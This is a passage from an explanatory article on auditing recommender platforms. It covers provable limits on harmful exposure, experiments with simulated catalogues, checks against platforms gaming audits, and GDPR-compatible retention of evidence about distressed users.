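With a limit of 0.20 and an α of 0.85, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful, whatever the platform does. If the auditor scored each item separately and the lowest-scoring harmful item scored 0.10, the same calculation would give a useless maximum of 200%.

The guarantee is useful only if the detector recognises at least one version of every kind of harmful content. If the highest score in one harmful class were 0.05, the limit would be 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately as uncertified until the detector improves.

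If every item has at most a 10% chance of a wrong label, the limit on expected harmful exposure rises from 23.5% to 33.5%. An average error rate of 10% would not guarantee this limit, because the platform could mostly show items that the auditor had wrongly labelled harmless.

#### The experiments

Burnat and Davidson generated 500 random catalogues, each with five harmless and five harmful classes, and calculated the platform's most profitable choice under a limit of 0.20. When the auditor scored items separately, the platform showed only harmful content. When the auditor gave every item in a class the highest score in that class, harmful exposure averaged 11.6%. With the class average instead, it was 26.6%, because low-scoring versions reduce the average for content the detector has recognised as harmful.

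Another test took its classes from HateCheck, a public set of cases for testing hate-speech detectors, but still used invented scores. The remedy reduced harmful exposure from 47.2% to 17.2%. The researchers also checked all 53,130 strategies possible in a small example where shares varied in steps of 5%, and none broke the limit.

The size of these reductions is weak evidence about real platforms. In the random catalogues, each harmful class had a low-scoring version that was also slightly more profitable, so the platform was bound to choose it. The limit follows from a proof and doesn't depend on those numbers, but it covers only switching between listed versions of the same content. It does not cover newly created versions, tampering with the labels, sampling error or lobbying over the rules.

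An overall limit on harmful content can also miss emotional targeting. If 16% of sessions belong to distressed users, a platform could show harmful content in every one of them and still stay below an overall limit of 23.5%. The auditor should therefore calculate the score for distressed sessions alone. A limit on harmful exposure in those sessions also limits the exposure gap, which can't be larger than the distressed users' exposure. In the shop, the auditor would put every form of credit offer in one class.

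### Other safeguards

An auditor can publish the definitions and pass mark in advance but keep the test dates, accounts and sampled sessions secret. The company then knows which behaviour has to change but not when someone will be checking.

If a company supplies a copy of its recommender, the auditor can run it on logged sessions and compare its propensities with the logged ones. If the logged propensity for an offer is 0.8 but the copy gives 0.5 for the same inputs, either the copy is not the system that made the offer or the log is incomplete. The auditor can also compare the offers shown to simulated accounts with those recorded in real customers' browsers. A difference may mean that the platform treats test accounts differently, or only that the test accounts behave unlike customers.

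Auditors should track an outcome such as missed payments alongside any exposure metric, because a shop can relabel a credit offer more easily than it can hide that customers aren't repaying.

### Keeping evidence without keeping a list of distressed people

European data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also prohibits processing health data except on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. If the shop's recommender uses a distress score, deleting the score makes it a hidden confounder for any later audit, but keeping it leaves the shop with a list of vulnerable customers that it might exploit or someone might steal.

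Recording the propensities and deleting the score is a reasonable compromise for off-policy evaluation, but the propensities can reveal the score. If the app shows a credit offer with a probability of 0.9 only when it scores a user as distressed, anyone who knows this can identify those users from their recorded propensities.

Counterfactual perturbation requires the full inputs, but only for a sample of customers. A shop with a million sessions a month could keep the inputs for a random 1% of users, or about 10,000 sessions. If one session in five is flagged, the roughly 2,000 flagged sessions would be enough to detect an exposure gap of about 4 percentage points by the formula used earlier for logs, though repeat visits would raise the smallest detectable gap somewhat. Sampling by user rather than by session also lets the auditor compare the same person's calm and distressed sessions.

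The shop would have to keep the sample for at least three months to see who missed a payment. After that, it could delete the individual records and keep only totals for groups large enough that nobody can identify anyone in them. Volunteers' mood reports should stay with the auditor, who can link them to the logs in a secure environment that the company's recommender team can't access.

A company may still cite privacy as a reason to keep no data. A regulator can make that harder by specifying the sample, the retention period and the place of analysis before the audit begins.
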